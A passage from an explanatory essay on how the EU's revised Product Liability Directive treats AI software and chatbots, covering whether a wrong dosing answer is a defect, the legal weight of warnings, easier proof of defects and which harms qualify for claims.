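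The old law was written for physical goods, and lawyers disagreed for decades about whether it covered software. The new Directive counts software as a product, including AI systems, whether they run on the customer's device or in the cloud. It exempts only free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A developer who sells a medical app built on a language model is the app's manufacturer. The model's provider can also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either.

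However, the Directive's recitals, or introductory notes, state that information is not a product, and give the content of e-books and media files as examples. This follows a 2021 decision of the EU's Court of Justice about an Austrian newspaper whose health column advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

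The courts have not decided whether a chatbot's wrong answer about a dose makes the software defective, and for language models this may be the most important question the Directive leaves open. A provider could argue that the answer is just bad advice, like the horseradish column. But the newspaper only carried a column that somebody else wrote, whereas a chatbot's answer is the output of the software itself. An app that calculates a dose wrongly is defective software on almost any reading, and it would be odd if the maker escaped liability because the app put the number in a sentence. The argument for treating the chatbot's answer as a defect seems stronger.

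A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the manufacturer presents the product, including its instructions, so warnings count. But under the recitals, a warning cannot make an unsafe product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The standard is what the public at large may expect, and the public is closer to the Munich judges' reader than to Riehl.

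This probably gives specific warnings more legal effect than general ones. If a dosing app states clearly that it is not suitable for children and refuses to accept a child's age, people are not entitled to expect safe doses for children from it. The warning "AI can make mistakes" doesn't identify a use to avoid, so a patient can do little about it except not use the app. A warning can still reduce what the manufacturer has to pay if the injured person was careless in ignoring it. But it can also weaken the manufacturer's defence. Under the Directive, unless a member state has restricted this defence, a manufacturer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, and a company that has published a warning about a particular failure will struggle to argue that.

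Manufacturers cannot exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person by contract. This rule does not automatically protect a developer that pays the patient and then asks its provider to contribute, because the liability cap in the provider's terms applies to that claim as far as national law allows. The developer may therefore have to pay for an error in a model it could neither inspect nor repair.

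The Directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it doesn't comply. The court can also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of harm, which could include some of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. When a case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect is likely. Without such rules, defendants could defeat many valid claims with the argument the clinic in Hamm tried, that nobody can trace an answer to its cause.

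The only harms that count are death, personal injury, medically recognised damage to mental health, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes do not count. Only individuals can claim, not companies. According to the recitals, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not enough to trigger liability.

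Walters and Moffatt could not have used the Directive even if they had lived in Europe, since Walters complained about his reputation and Moffatt had lost part of an air fare. The Munich publishers could not use it either, because they are companies. Starbuck says that the false accusations have left him afraid for his family, but he would need a medically recognised condition to claim. A job applicant whom a ranking tool rejects because of her sex would have to rely on discrimination law instead. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims like hers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.
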